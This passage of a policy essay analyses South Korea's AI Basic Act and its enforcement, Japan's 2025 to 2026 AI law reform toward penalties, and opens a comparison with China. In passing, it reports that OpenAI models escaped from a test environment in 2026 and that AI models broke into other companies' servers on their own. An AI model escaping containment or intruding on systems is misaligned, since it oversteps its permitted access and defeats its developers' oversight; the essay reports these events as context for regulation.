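Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and label what it produces. They must clearly mark images, sound or video that people could mistake for reality. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, officials allow a chatbot or game to show a notice or logo on the screen but require a clearer label on files that users can download and share.

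ITIF wants the Assembly to abolish compulsory labels, arguing that watermarks break easily and don't directly address disinformation or fraud. It is right that fraudsters will remove labels, but labels can still prevent many honest mistakes because most people who see a synthetic video didn't make it.

Separate duties apply to the most capable models. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used in training. As a rule of thumb, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. In 2024, the European Union set its threshold for similar duties a tenth as high.

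Besides crossing the threshold, the model must use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broadly affecting basic rights. Its developer must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for managing them, and report these measures to the science ministry.

The AI Basic Act puts frontier safety, which I-KOREA 4.0 and the 2020 ethics standards had left out, into binding Korean law. The foreign rules and summits of 2023 and 2024 explain this change better than an industrial slogan or a domestic scandal does.

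ITIF objects that computing power is a poor predictor of risk, and would rather have the AI Safety Institute test systems in use and publish the findings. A small model can do harm in a hospital, and testing there would be worthwhile. But tests after release come too late if a model helps someone make a weapon, or if it escapes while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did. With a computing threshold, a developer knows before training begins whether the duties are likely to apply.

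### Thirty million won

The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, about $21,000. In 2021, the privacy commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay more than three times that amount for misusing people's messages.

The Act also allows few immediate fines. According to DLA Piper, the ministry can fine a company for failing to give advance notice of high-impact or generative AI, for failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, or for disobeying an order. If a company neglects risk management for a hospital system or a frontier model, or leaves a deepfake unlabelled, the ministry must first investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

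An order to suspend a service could cost a company far more than 30 million won, so the ministry has more power than the fine alone gives it. But the maximum fine for defying the order is also 30 million won. A large company with a profitable product might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, though it would risk its reputation and its relations with the government. In the European Union, the fine for breaking the labelling rules can be up to 3% of turnover. For a company with sales of one trillion won, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

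The low fines fit the government's stated aims. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that officials emphasized promotion over regulation when they prepared the decree. When the Act took effect, the science ministry told Digital Today that it followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and had kept duties and sanctions for businesses low. Its draft decree also treated companies that meet comparable duties under sector laws as complying with the Act. This spares a medical device maker from doing the same paperwork twice, and patients lose no protection if the older law is equally strict.

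### The grace period

The Ministry of Science and ICT then postponed most enforcement. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, with help for companies that were trying to comply. The ministry has also generally suspended fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations. The human rights exception could be broad, depending on how the ministry interprets it, since a program that rejects women may violate their rights without injuring anyone.

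Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry replied that it would harm competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). The dispute arose partly from the narrow definition of the systems subject to safety duties. APC (2025), in research with the digital rights group Jinbonet, also criticises the lack of banned uses, the weak penalties and the poor remedies for people harmed by AI.

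ITIF had asked for a grace period in which companies would receive warnings and guidance before any fine. The ministry went further and also held back most investigations. Officials can defend this on practical grounds, because the draft decree was open for public comment until 22 December 2025, a month before the Act took effect, which left companies little time to study the final rules.

Because the period is "at least one year", the ministry can extend it beyond January 2027, and the same disagreement applies to an extension. Businesses can argue that they shouldn't be fined for breaking rules whose scope remains unclear. This is fair, because lawyers were still debating in November 2026 which companies the Act covers. But an investigation is one of the main ways to settle such a question. The Scatter Lab decision, for example, clarified what counts as consent. If the ministry keeps postponing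 investigations until the rules are clear, it will lack the cases that could clarify them. It could resume investigations and corrective orders without fining first offenders, which would address much of the industry's concern and give people some protection.

Calls to revise the Act began before anyone had tried to enforce it. Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that legislators wrote it before they fully understood how fast the technology was moving or how each industry would use it, and that debate on amendments should start at once. Frequent revision is part of agile governance, but the government would be revising duties whose effects it had not yet observed.

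The European Union was delaying some of its own rules in the same months. Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyeok-woo (2026), in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act Begins*, report that it moved the deadline for high-risk systems in hiring, education and credit scoring to December 2027, and for those built into machines and medical devices to August 2028. South Korea's duties for similar systems therefore came into force nearly two years earlier, although the European Union had already banned some uses of AI and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Foreign law had already shaped the Korean rules once, and the jurist Choi Kyoung-jin told Lee and Nam that Korean officials might consult the European criteria when they revise the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

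### Outside the Act

Article 4 exempts AI for national defence and security. The Act therefore doesn't apply to armed robots like those Schwab described on the border between the two Koreas, even though they could threaten life more directly than AI in any of the areas the Act lists as high-impact.

The objection to the Act's military exemption is that it came without substitute rules for military AI. Governments often keep military equipment out of civilian product law, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. When members of the Assembly's judiciary committee questioned the bill's scope in December 2024, the science ministry answered that "follow-up legislation can be enacted", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Almost two years later, a separate defence law was still only planned.

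### The bank that provides no AI

At a seminar on AI law in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, drew attention to a gap in the Act's coverage of civilian AI. *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports Kang's example of a financial company that screens loan applications with a model it built itself. The company might argue that it has no duties under the Act, even though loan assessment is on the Act's list.

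The Act regulates two kinds of business. A developer develops AI and provides it, while a "use business" offers products or services with AI that another organisation developed. A bank that builds its own model and keeps it in-house could conclude that it is neither, because it provides customers with loans rather than the model and doesn't use another organisation's AI.

The bank would then have no duty to tell applicants that software had been used to assess them. Kang stressed the importance of that notice, because a woman who doesn't know that a model was used to reject her can hardly challenge the decision or ask for redress. Whether she received a notice might also depend on who wrote the software, since the bank would find it much harder to deny that it was a use business if it had bought an identical model from a supplier.

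Kang claimed only that the wording could be read to exempt the bank, and that the government should rule out that reading. A good reply to the bank is that lenders are the people who assess loans, so legislators had little reason to list loan assessment unless they meant lenders to have duties. Nobody can be sure this reply would succeed until the ministry or a court decides a case.

The applicant may have some protection under South Korea's privacy law. Yang notes that Article 37-2 gives people rights of consent and information when AI uses their personal data. As in the Lee Luda case, an older general law may help her more than one written for AI.

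The example also shows a weakness of absorption. The Act defines an "affected person" separately from a "user", so its drafters understood that AI can harm people who never chose it. Yet the duty of notice is owed only to users. A company that wants customers to trust its AI product has a commercial reason to inform the buyer. Here the bank both buys and uses the model, while the loan applicant is only an affected person and is not owed notice.

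Kang also said it is unclear whether the category of loans and similar decisions extends to insurance premiums or automatic investment, and whether hiring includes other decisions about staff. Even if a bank employee approves or rejects applicants after seeing the model's score, someone still has to establish how far the score determined the result. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" class for systems that might hurt consumers but fall outside the Act.

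Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said at the same seminar that AI agents carry out many steps in a short time, so after an accident it can be hard to tell which step went wrong and whether the developer or the operator was to blame. Jung wants companies to keep records from which investigators can reconstruct events, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent, but checking only at the end may be too late to prevent damage. Jung also finds that the Act contains too little about compensation, but wants the social and economic effects of any new rules assessed before they are introduced.

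### The amendments of July 2026

The Assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect, by merging nine bills. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes the amendment as largely a legal basis for initiatives that the government had already announced. Some parts applied from January 2026, and the rest, which required a revised decree, began on 21 July.

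Shin & Kim's *Draft Amendments to the AI Basic Act Decree to Strengthen the AI Industry* (2026) sets out the main changes in the draft decree. Public bodies must consider AI products and services first when buying, and ministries can ask the state venture fund to plan investments in AI start-ups. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the science ministry's permission and can receive money, equipment and administrative help for them.

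To benefit from the buying preference, a supplier can ask the official AI promotion association to confirm that its product uses AI. The association doesn't have to confirm that the product is safe or fair. If a city is choosing between ordinary software that assigns welfare visits reliably and an AI system that overlooks people without smartphones, the preference favours the AI system. If that system counts as high-impact, the separate preference for systems with an impact assessment may push the city towards a better AI system, but not towards the ordinary software.

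The amendment also introduced "AI-vulnerable groups", which the Act defines as people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and requires officials to let them take part in policy-making. The draft decree included disabled people, people over 65, welfare recipients, jobseekers, farmers, fishers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small companies outside the capital region. The state can pay all or part of the cost of AI services for many of them.

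This is generous and continues Moon Jae-in's "human-centred" approach, but it defines vulnerability as a lack of access to AI. An elderly man who can't afford a good AI assistant belongs to a vulnerable group because of his age and limited access, while a middle-aged engineer in Seoul whom a bank's model treats unfairly doesn't, even though AI has harmed her more. The amendment offers some protection by strengthening the position of vulnerable groups in impact assessments, but the law still requires only an effort to carry out those assessments.

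### From the fourth revolution to AX

By the time the Act took effect, the government had replaced the institutions and slogan of the Moon years. The main policy term is now AI transformation, or AX, which means rebuilding industry and government around AI. South Korea aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

The National AI Strategy Committee took on the coordinating role of President Moon's committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The government formed it in September 2025 by enlarging and renaming the National AI Committee, its predecessor under the Act. South Korea's president chairs the new committee, which has more power than Moon's did. When it recommends changing a law, the ministry in charge must draw up a plan to do so. Its eight subcommittees help review the AI budget, which grew from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) in 2026.

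ITIF likes this central direction of money and strategy but fears that the committee will become a "de facto master regulator". It argues that the health ministry understands medical AI better than a general committee can, and that the same is true of the transport ministry and self-driving cars. Greater authority could improve safety if the committee used it to make a reluctant ministry act. Nobody did this when the science ministry left its power over emergency shutdowns unused. But greater authority could also help a president remove protections that a specialist ministry wanted to keep.

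The subcommittees cover technology and infrastructure, data, global cooperation, society, science and talent, defence and security, industry, and the public sector. Neither ethics nor safety has its own subcommittee, though either may come up in several of them.

In February 2026 the committee and the science ministry issued the Korea AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, after about 100 meetings and an overnight debate. It is also the first master plan under the Act. The Action Plan describes the country as being at a crossroads that will decide whether the economy returns to growth, and presents AI as the main way to achieve growth and a better quality of life. It cites the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 as the competition. I-KOREA 4.0 opened with the same two concerns in 2017.

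The plan has three policy pillars: an ecosystem for innovation, a nationwide transformation based on AI, and a contribution to a global "AI basic society". These pillars are divided into twelve fields, including AX for industry, the public sector and the regions, as well as "AI regulatory innovation". None of the fields has ethics or safety in its title, whereas the 2019 strategy devoted the last of its nine strategies to them. One reason may be that the AI Basic Act now covers them. A separate statute promotes AI in government offices, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use*.

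The government dropped the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" but kept most of the policy, which is strong evidence that the phrase itself had a weak effect. It doesn't prove that framing in general has a weak effect, because AX and the race for third place also present AI as an industrial contest and make delay look like the main danger, as the older slogan did. Since the framing stayed the same, the change of name is not evidence of what officials would have done without it.

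### 477 bills

Members of the Assembly proposed 477 bills that mention AI in the roughly 29 months to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. Kim Dong-won (2026) calculates in *AI Legislation to Give Priority to Amending Existing Laws* that the monthly rate was about 4.7 times the previous Assembly's.

The Strategy Committee responded on 6 November 2026 with a framework for all ministries. If the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its decrees before they propose a new act. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that businesses should be able to predict the law and citizens should feel safe, as Jo Byeo-ri reported for the Electronic Times. The rule makes sense for both business and safety, because a company could easily face two definitions of the same system with so many bills in progress,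 and an amendment can be as strict as a new act.

The framework sorts AI laws into four classes: development, AX, safety and trust, and the prevention of misuse. Its exceptions are less balanced. The committee will consider a separate law for defence and security, where the Basic Act left a gap. The framework also allows separate laws where speed matters for industrial competitiveness, such as those for AI data centres. For duties on companies, it favours clarifying existing standards over adding new ones. It provides for quick legislation against misuse when a danger to life, health or basic rights has become real and existing laws are inadequate.

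Industry can therefore obtain a new law because it expects to need one, but people at risk from AI must usually wait until harm has occurred. This is close to applying "permit first, regulate later" to lawmaking as well as to new products. *'AI Legislative Framework' Puts the Basic Act First* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) lists an immediate response to "dysfunction" among the four basic directions, the same word the 2019 strategy used for AI's harms. The promise of speed is new, however, and would be valuable if the government kept it, since the Assembly took almost four years after Lee Luda to pass an AI law.

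At the same meeting the committee approved a system for sharing data among public bodies, which already connects 848 institutions. This continues the work on government records that began with the plan of December 2016. The committee also set up seven task forces, with targets and deadlines:

| Task force | Target |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ten additions to the national action plan by June 2027 |
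| Cyber resilience | A way to diagnose AI security, and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in data centres, by March 2027 |
| Data | A plan to secure at least one trillion tokens of training data |
| Korean AI technology | Tests of at least ten combinations of domestic models and chips, and three services in use at five or more sites |

The other three deal with young people, international cooperation, and culture. All seven were due to start work at the end of November.

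The superintelligence task force is the clearest departure from the pattern of the Moon years. The 2020 ethics standards were based on the assumption that AI would not think and act for itself. Now a team under the committee's vice-chair has seven months to prepare the country for AI that may surpass people. The team aims to find ten tasks that would strengthen the action plan for an age of superintelligence. That wording could equally describe work to keep such systems under control, a programme to build them before competitors do, or help for workers they replace. The target measures output, as did the counts of approvals and sales used for the sandboxes.

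The members could give the task force a safety purpose without waiting for a new act, in keeping with the committee's rule. The first of the ten tasks could be to issue the emergency shutdown measures that existing law allows.

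## Japan's AI law, 2025 to 2026: from promotion to proposed penalties

On 26 December 2024, the day South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act, a panel of experts in Tokyo approved plans for a much lighter law. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, which contained no penalties, on 28 May 2025. Eighteen months later, a government working group proposed penalties for providers of the most capable AI who defy the government. In early December 2026, officials were turning the proposal into a bill.

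### A law to promote AI

The experts had been studying possible AI rules since July 2024. The official summary of their interim report (2025) starts from the premise that many people in Japan were uneasy about AI and that the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. The experts wanted the government to ensure transparency and other safeguards while promoting AI. The Cabinet Office had reasoned similarly in 2022, when it listed ethics among the conditions for "social acceptance".

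According to Jiji Press's *Legislation to Secure AI Companies' Cooperation* (2024), they warned that excessive regulation could obstruct innovation, and they wanted legal rules only where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily. But they wanted a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information.

The Act follows these priorities. Its purpose clause begins by describing AI as a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025), whereas the Korean Act begins with human rights and dignity. An early Cabinet Office outline of the bill put the industry's international competitiveness in the first of four principles, and transparency and appropriate use in the third. Officials wanted Japan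 to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI", according to the government's summary of the Act.

Ten of the Act's 28 articles concern an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and which includes every cabinet minister. Another article requires an AI Basic Plan. Three ministries had competed for control of AI policy for years before the Act placed it at the top of the government.

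Article 16 contains the government's main means of dealing with harm. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, an online newspaper, officials collect information on how companies develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the government may publish a company's name. Article 7 calls for companies that use AI to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

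If a recruitment program rejected qualified women, officials could study the case, advise the employer to fix the program and perhaps name the company. A large Japanese employer would probably comply, but a foreign company with no office in Tokyo has less to lose by ignoring the advice.

### Two plans in seven months

The government approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, four days after issuing guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. According to the OECD, the plan's principles include promoting innovation while reducing risks, and agile policymaking. The emphasis on agile policymaking continues METI's long campaign for rules that officials can revise often.

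Officials were revising the plan within about six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the June 2026 draft, written with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, stressed the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI. The government planned to work with foreign agencies and AI developers on such risks, and to support technology for detecting AI-generated content.

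The public had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that the government couldn't properly hear from industry in that time and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the December guidelines. A short deadline is even harder on patients' groups and trade unions, which are less likely to have a policy department ready to reply.

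On 10 July 2026 the Strategic Headquarters settled the draft of the second plan under the banner "Japan AX". In remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised concentrated public and private investment in vertical AI, which is built for a particular industry or type of work, such as hospital record-keeping, and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. The government would choose fields that could make industry more competitive, fields short of workers, and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity.

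Takaichi's programme also covered safety. She promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised a fundamental review of regulations and administrative rules on the assumption that people will use AI. The phrase "trustworthy AI" linked these aims, since AX meant running all of society on AI that people could trust.

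On the same day, the upper house passed a revision of privacy law that eased limits on using personal data to develop AI and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). South Korea made a similar change six weeks later. Officials in both countries were loosening the rules on data used to develop AI while paying more attention to the dangers of its output.

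### What became of Society 5.0

In her July remarks, Takaichi spoke of making Japan "strong and prosperous" and of rebuilding government, industry and daily life through AX. She did not mention Society 5.0. Her Liberal Democratic Party had already chosen a new national goal, an "AI-driven state", in its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). The white paper argued in its summary that the nation's rise or decline would depend on how quickly, widely and safely it made the change.

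Much of Society 5.0 survives under the new name, AX. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office justifies AX by citing Japan's shrinking population, weak investment and stagnant wages. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about 15 million in 30 years. The Cabinet Office cites an estimate that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to the work of about 12 million people. In October, officials outlined a government of 2030 in which people receive support without having to apply, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government AI Panel Presents Draft Picture of "AX" in 2030* (2026). This is close to the 2016 promise that everyone would receive the services they needed.

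A speech about AI doesn't determine whether the five-year science and technology plan that began in 2026 keeps the phrase Society 5.0, which first became official policy through an earlier plan in that series. Even if the new plan keeps it, the prime minister could explain the government's whole AI programme without it.

In an October 2025 METI presentation on industrial competitiveness and AI safety, an official named Tsuruoka described the "AI revolution" as a second chance for Japan, which had achieved little in the internet revolution. In 2024 the country ran a "digital deficit", paying 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from its own. The deficit would grow if Japan depended on foreign AI as well. The 2016 growth strategy contained a similar warning.

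### A stronger safety institute

The ruling party was pressing for a stronger safety institute before the second plan. On 19 December 2025 its AI subcommittee issued an urgent proposal on the AI Safety Institute, which Japan had founded in 2024 after the Bletchley summit. The subcommittee took the British institute as its benchmark. It wanted leading developers around the world to commission the Japanese institute to evaluate their most capable models before release. The institute would at first rely on other public and private bodies for these evaluations, then build the skills and equipment to do them alone. It would also expand its work on AI-enabled cyberattacks and defences against them.

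This went well beyond publishing guidance, but the testing would still be voluntary, so a company that was cutting corners could avoid it.

The subcommittee argued that the institute would form the core of "trustworthy AI", which Japan could then spread around the world. This is another case of absorption, but here it would have funded evaluation of the severe risks that the growth plans of the 2010s left out.

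### What the working group proposed

On 28 October 2026 a Cabinet Office working group chaired by Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, began reviewing the Act. Its seven members included two other professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren, but nobody from a trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation.

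At the first meeting, members found that Article 16 worked only in part. It assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Members also noticed a gap between the Act and Japan's older industry-specific laws, which cover users of AI such as doctors and banks but not companies that are still developing a model or experimenting on it. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 were still at that stage.

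Officials presented a draft on 11 November that divided AI into systems above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into specified severe ones and all others. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system poses a specified severe risk. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover all other cases.

The working group's outline of 18 November, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes in detail, contained duties to take safety measures and to report, powers to make recommendations and issue orders, penalties, and a larger role for the safety institute. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

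| Matter | The law in December 2026 | The proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Companies that use AI should cooperate with government policy | Providers of high-performance AI must take measures against specified severe risks |
| Information | Officials collect it and depend on companies' goodwill | Providers must report serious harm and answer official requests |
| Government powers | Guidance, advice and information | Recommendations, then binding orders |
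| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |
| Safety institute | Tests models if developers cooperate | A larger role, not yet defined |

The specified risks are that people use AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that AI behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. IT Home's *Japan Plans to Amend AI Law* (2026), a Chinese account of a story by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, gives examples of the duties. Providers would have to make their AI refuse to answer questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own.

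A provider would fall under the law if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in such harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The working group would also apply the second condition to foreign companies. Jiji believes that officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The new provisions would not penalize people who only use AI. The working group was also reluctant to impose the full duties on a company that builds another provider's model into its own product, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

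The outline contains no numerical threshold. Officials compared the European Union's law, which presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, with laws in California and other American states that set the threshold at 10²⁶. South Korea also uses 10²⁶. One objection at the first meeting was that the computing power needed for dangerous abilities will fall, so the government should also measure what a model can do. A law could use both, with computing power determining which models developers must test and the test results determining which duties apply.

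The working group also set no maximum penalty and no date for sending a bill to the Diet. An earlier Kyodo story, relayed by IT Home, said the overall reform plan was expected at the end of 2026. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year, on-site inspections and a bill in the ordinary Diet session of 2027. Neither the outline nor the news agencies' stories confirm these details. If the reported maximum fine is right, it would be about thirty times South Korea's.

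### Penalties for defiance

The working group calls its penalties "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would breach its duty but face no immediate punishment. According to Kyodo, the government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation, and impose a penalty only if the provider disobeyed the order.

If a researcher told officials that a company's released model gave detailed help with a biological weapon, they could recommend a fix, and a sensible company would make it within days. The procedure works well in this case, and officials don't have to prove negligence in court. But if the first sign of trouble were an outbreak, all the harm might already be done. The company could then obey every order and pay nothing under the AI law, however careless it had been.

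The argument for indirect penalties is that nobody yet knows which precautions are enough. To punish every failure, a government would have to define failure in advance, and companies might do only what the definition required. Requests and orders let officials respond to dangers they didn't foresee. This approach is reasonable for a new kind of risk, but it gives less protection where the first accident could be catastrophic. Participants in the first meeting raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where people's safety is at stake, but the outline rejects direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing and using AI.

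South Korea chose a similar procedure for its frontier models, so both governments have made defiance the main offence.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the local arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office has withheld the submissions of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan, so their influence is impossible to judge.

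Anthropic Japan told the working group that voluntary action by developers was insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier companies only, with binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept each other's model evaluations, so that a developer would need only one evaluation. Google advised against a rigid approach and against any duties before release. It wanted to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan, but thought safety standards should apply to all companies, regardless of their size, their country or whether they publish their models' weights.

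Google's limit would save companies from reporting trivial faults, but it would also keep officials from hearing about near misses. If a model breaks out of a test and someone stops it before it does damage, investigators can learn almost as much as they would from a disaster.

SB Intuitions wanted the law to cover services provided from abroad, because otherwise Japanese companies would bear the burden of compliance while foreign rivals ignored the law. The working group adopted this suggestion and several others from companies, including protection for trade secrets and fewer duplicate reports.

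### Why the government changed course

New AI capabilities best explain the bill's timing. The working group cited growing concern since 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI, and limited the proposed duties to these dangers. The example of AI breaking into other companies' servers closely matches that summer's incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Jiji also cites rising cyberattacks that use AI as background to the bill.

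Foreign laws explain the proposal's design better than its timing. The outline cites the European Union and California, and officials want Japan's rules to fit those abroad. But the European Union had already adopted its AI Act when Japan passed a law without penalties in 2025, so foreign example alone was not enough to make Japan propose them. Foreign laws did reduce the added burden of a binding law, because large developers already have to manage severe risks under those laws and can reuse much of that work in Japan.

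According to the outline, some companies also did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. It doesn't identify the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders can't tell how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals are direct evidence that the 2025 Act's softer approach was weak, and they explain why the working group made a duty to report so prominent.

The treatment of safety as part of "trustworthy AI" is a weaker explanation, but it helps show why a government so keen on AI could accept new duties. Takaichi presented trust as something AX needs, and the party's white paper called for replacing arguments over how much to regulate with the "design of trust". The working group wrote that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI and raising competitiveness did not need to change.

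However, if officials had mainly wanted to win over hesitant users, they would probably have targeted other harms. Figures that officials presented in October show that only 8.9% used generative AI in health, care and welfare, and only 12.4% in transport and logistics. A nursing home manager is more likely to worry about a wrong dose, a leak of residents' records or an unfair decision than about a terrorist. The proposed duties leave the first three to existing laws and guidelines.

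Japan therefore moved towards hard law on frontier safety while leaving its approach to ordinary AI ethics unchanged. It kept the growth framing, which fits the weak-effect hypothesis, because incidents changed the policy while the slogan and the industrial aims remained. Self-interest may also have played a part. The companies most clearly in view are American, so the duties might place little burden on Japanese industry, much like the Hiroshima code in 2023. A low threshold, however, would bring in Japanese developers too.

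Deregulation continued alongside the review. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that on 22 October 2026 a new council under the chief cabinet secretary put AX, principles for reform and the review of the Act on the same agenda. It also reported that the government was asking companies which rules hindered them. In November a separate panel began considering how much of the work reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is liable when an AI agent places orders that exceed its user's budget. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, another council aims to recommend by about May 2027 which rules to relax for AI and self-driving vehicles.

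Some of the reformers want to strengthen regulation as well as relax it. In a June 2026 opinion, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council asked for rules based on performance and results instead of detailed specifications, and for new or stronger rules where the risk requires them. They also asked for better enforcement. METI's earlier plans for goal-based regulation depended on this, but METI never secured it for AI.

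### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law can point out that Japan's laws on medicine, finance, privacy and crime already apply to the use of AI, and that a general AI law could duplicate them. At the working group's first meeting, members warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law. They also feared that companies unsure whether a rule covered them would avoid useful work, and that rules Japan couldn't enforce abroad would burden only domestic firms.

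Another argument for non-binding guidelines is that they can be revised quickly. The communications ministry and METI can change their AI Guidelines for Business without waiting for the Diet, and they plan to update them in March 2027. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Business Guidelines to Be Updated Next March* (2026) reports that the update will cover AI agents and robots, with advice on giving a system as few permissions as possible and on stopping it when something goes wrong. This would bring back controllability, which Japanese officials had dropped as a separate principle by 2019, as practical advice that developers can use long before any amendment takes effect. The government has also used non-binding rules to urge companies to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

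The strongest argument for the 2025 Act is that its drafters expected to revise it. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the law is working and act if necessary, and the working group began about fourteen months after the Act took full effect. If the Diet had written detailed duties in early 2025, it might have aimed them at the wrong dangers. South Korea passed a stricter law but then suspended most fines for at least a year, so in 2026 the two countries differed less in practice than in law.

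This argument holds as long as legal rules replace soft law where it fails. In December 2024 the experts wanted legal rules where the government could not expect voluntary action, and the companies that refused to answer its inquiries meet that condition. A duty to answer would apply to them without burdening the thousands of firms that pose no comparable danger. A bank or an employer that ignores advice about an unfair system might well meet the same condition, but the proposed penalties would not cover it.

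## Comparisons with China, Taiwan and France

South Korea and Japan adopted the Davos slogan "Fourth Industrial Revolution" at the same time, then relied on voluntary AI ethics for years. Describing AI as an industrial revolution may have kept them from regulating it. If so, other governments that described AI this way should also have held off on regulation. China is the hardest case for this theory to explain, because its government planned for an AI-led industrial transformation in 2017 and had three sets of binding AI rules in force by August 2023.

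### An industrial plan with legal deadlines

Chinese officials had their own growth slogans. In 2016 they issued an AI plan under the label "Internet+", hoping to "cultivate new momentum for economic development", according to CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in July 2017 with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI "the core driving force for a new round of industrial transformation", according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Like Schwab, the State Council placed AI in a sequence with earlier technological and industrial revolutions.

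The State Council wanted the core AI industry to grow from over 150 billion yuan in 2020 to over 1 trillion in 2030. It also set dates for regulation, with the first ethical norms and rules in some areas due by 2020, an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess AI's security by 2025, and more comprehensive laws by 2030. South Korea's national strategy, two and a half years later, set a date for a voluntary code but only raised the possibility of a framework law.

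Much of the Chinese plan's reasoning was the same as in Seoul and Tokyo. In an example of absorption, the State Council promised "laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI" and wanted safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots so that industry could use these technologies quickly. It also named job losses and privacy violations among the risks, and asked for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

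Under China's plan, AI would also "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. This went well beyond the crime prediction and prison cameras in South Korea's strategy, because it would put the whole population under observation.

### What the rules of 2022 and 2023 require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued three sets of rules together with other agencies. Each set protects individuals from some harms and also protects the state's control of information.

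| Rules | In force | Protection for individuals | Protection for state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | A way to switch off personalised recommendations, and limits on addictive design and unfair pricing | Approved values on front pages and trending lists |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Labels on realistic fakes, and consent before someone edits a person's face or voice | Real-name checks, content review and action against rumours |
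| Generative AI | August 2023 | Measures against discrimination, and lawful training data | "Core Socialist Values" and no content that incites subversion |

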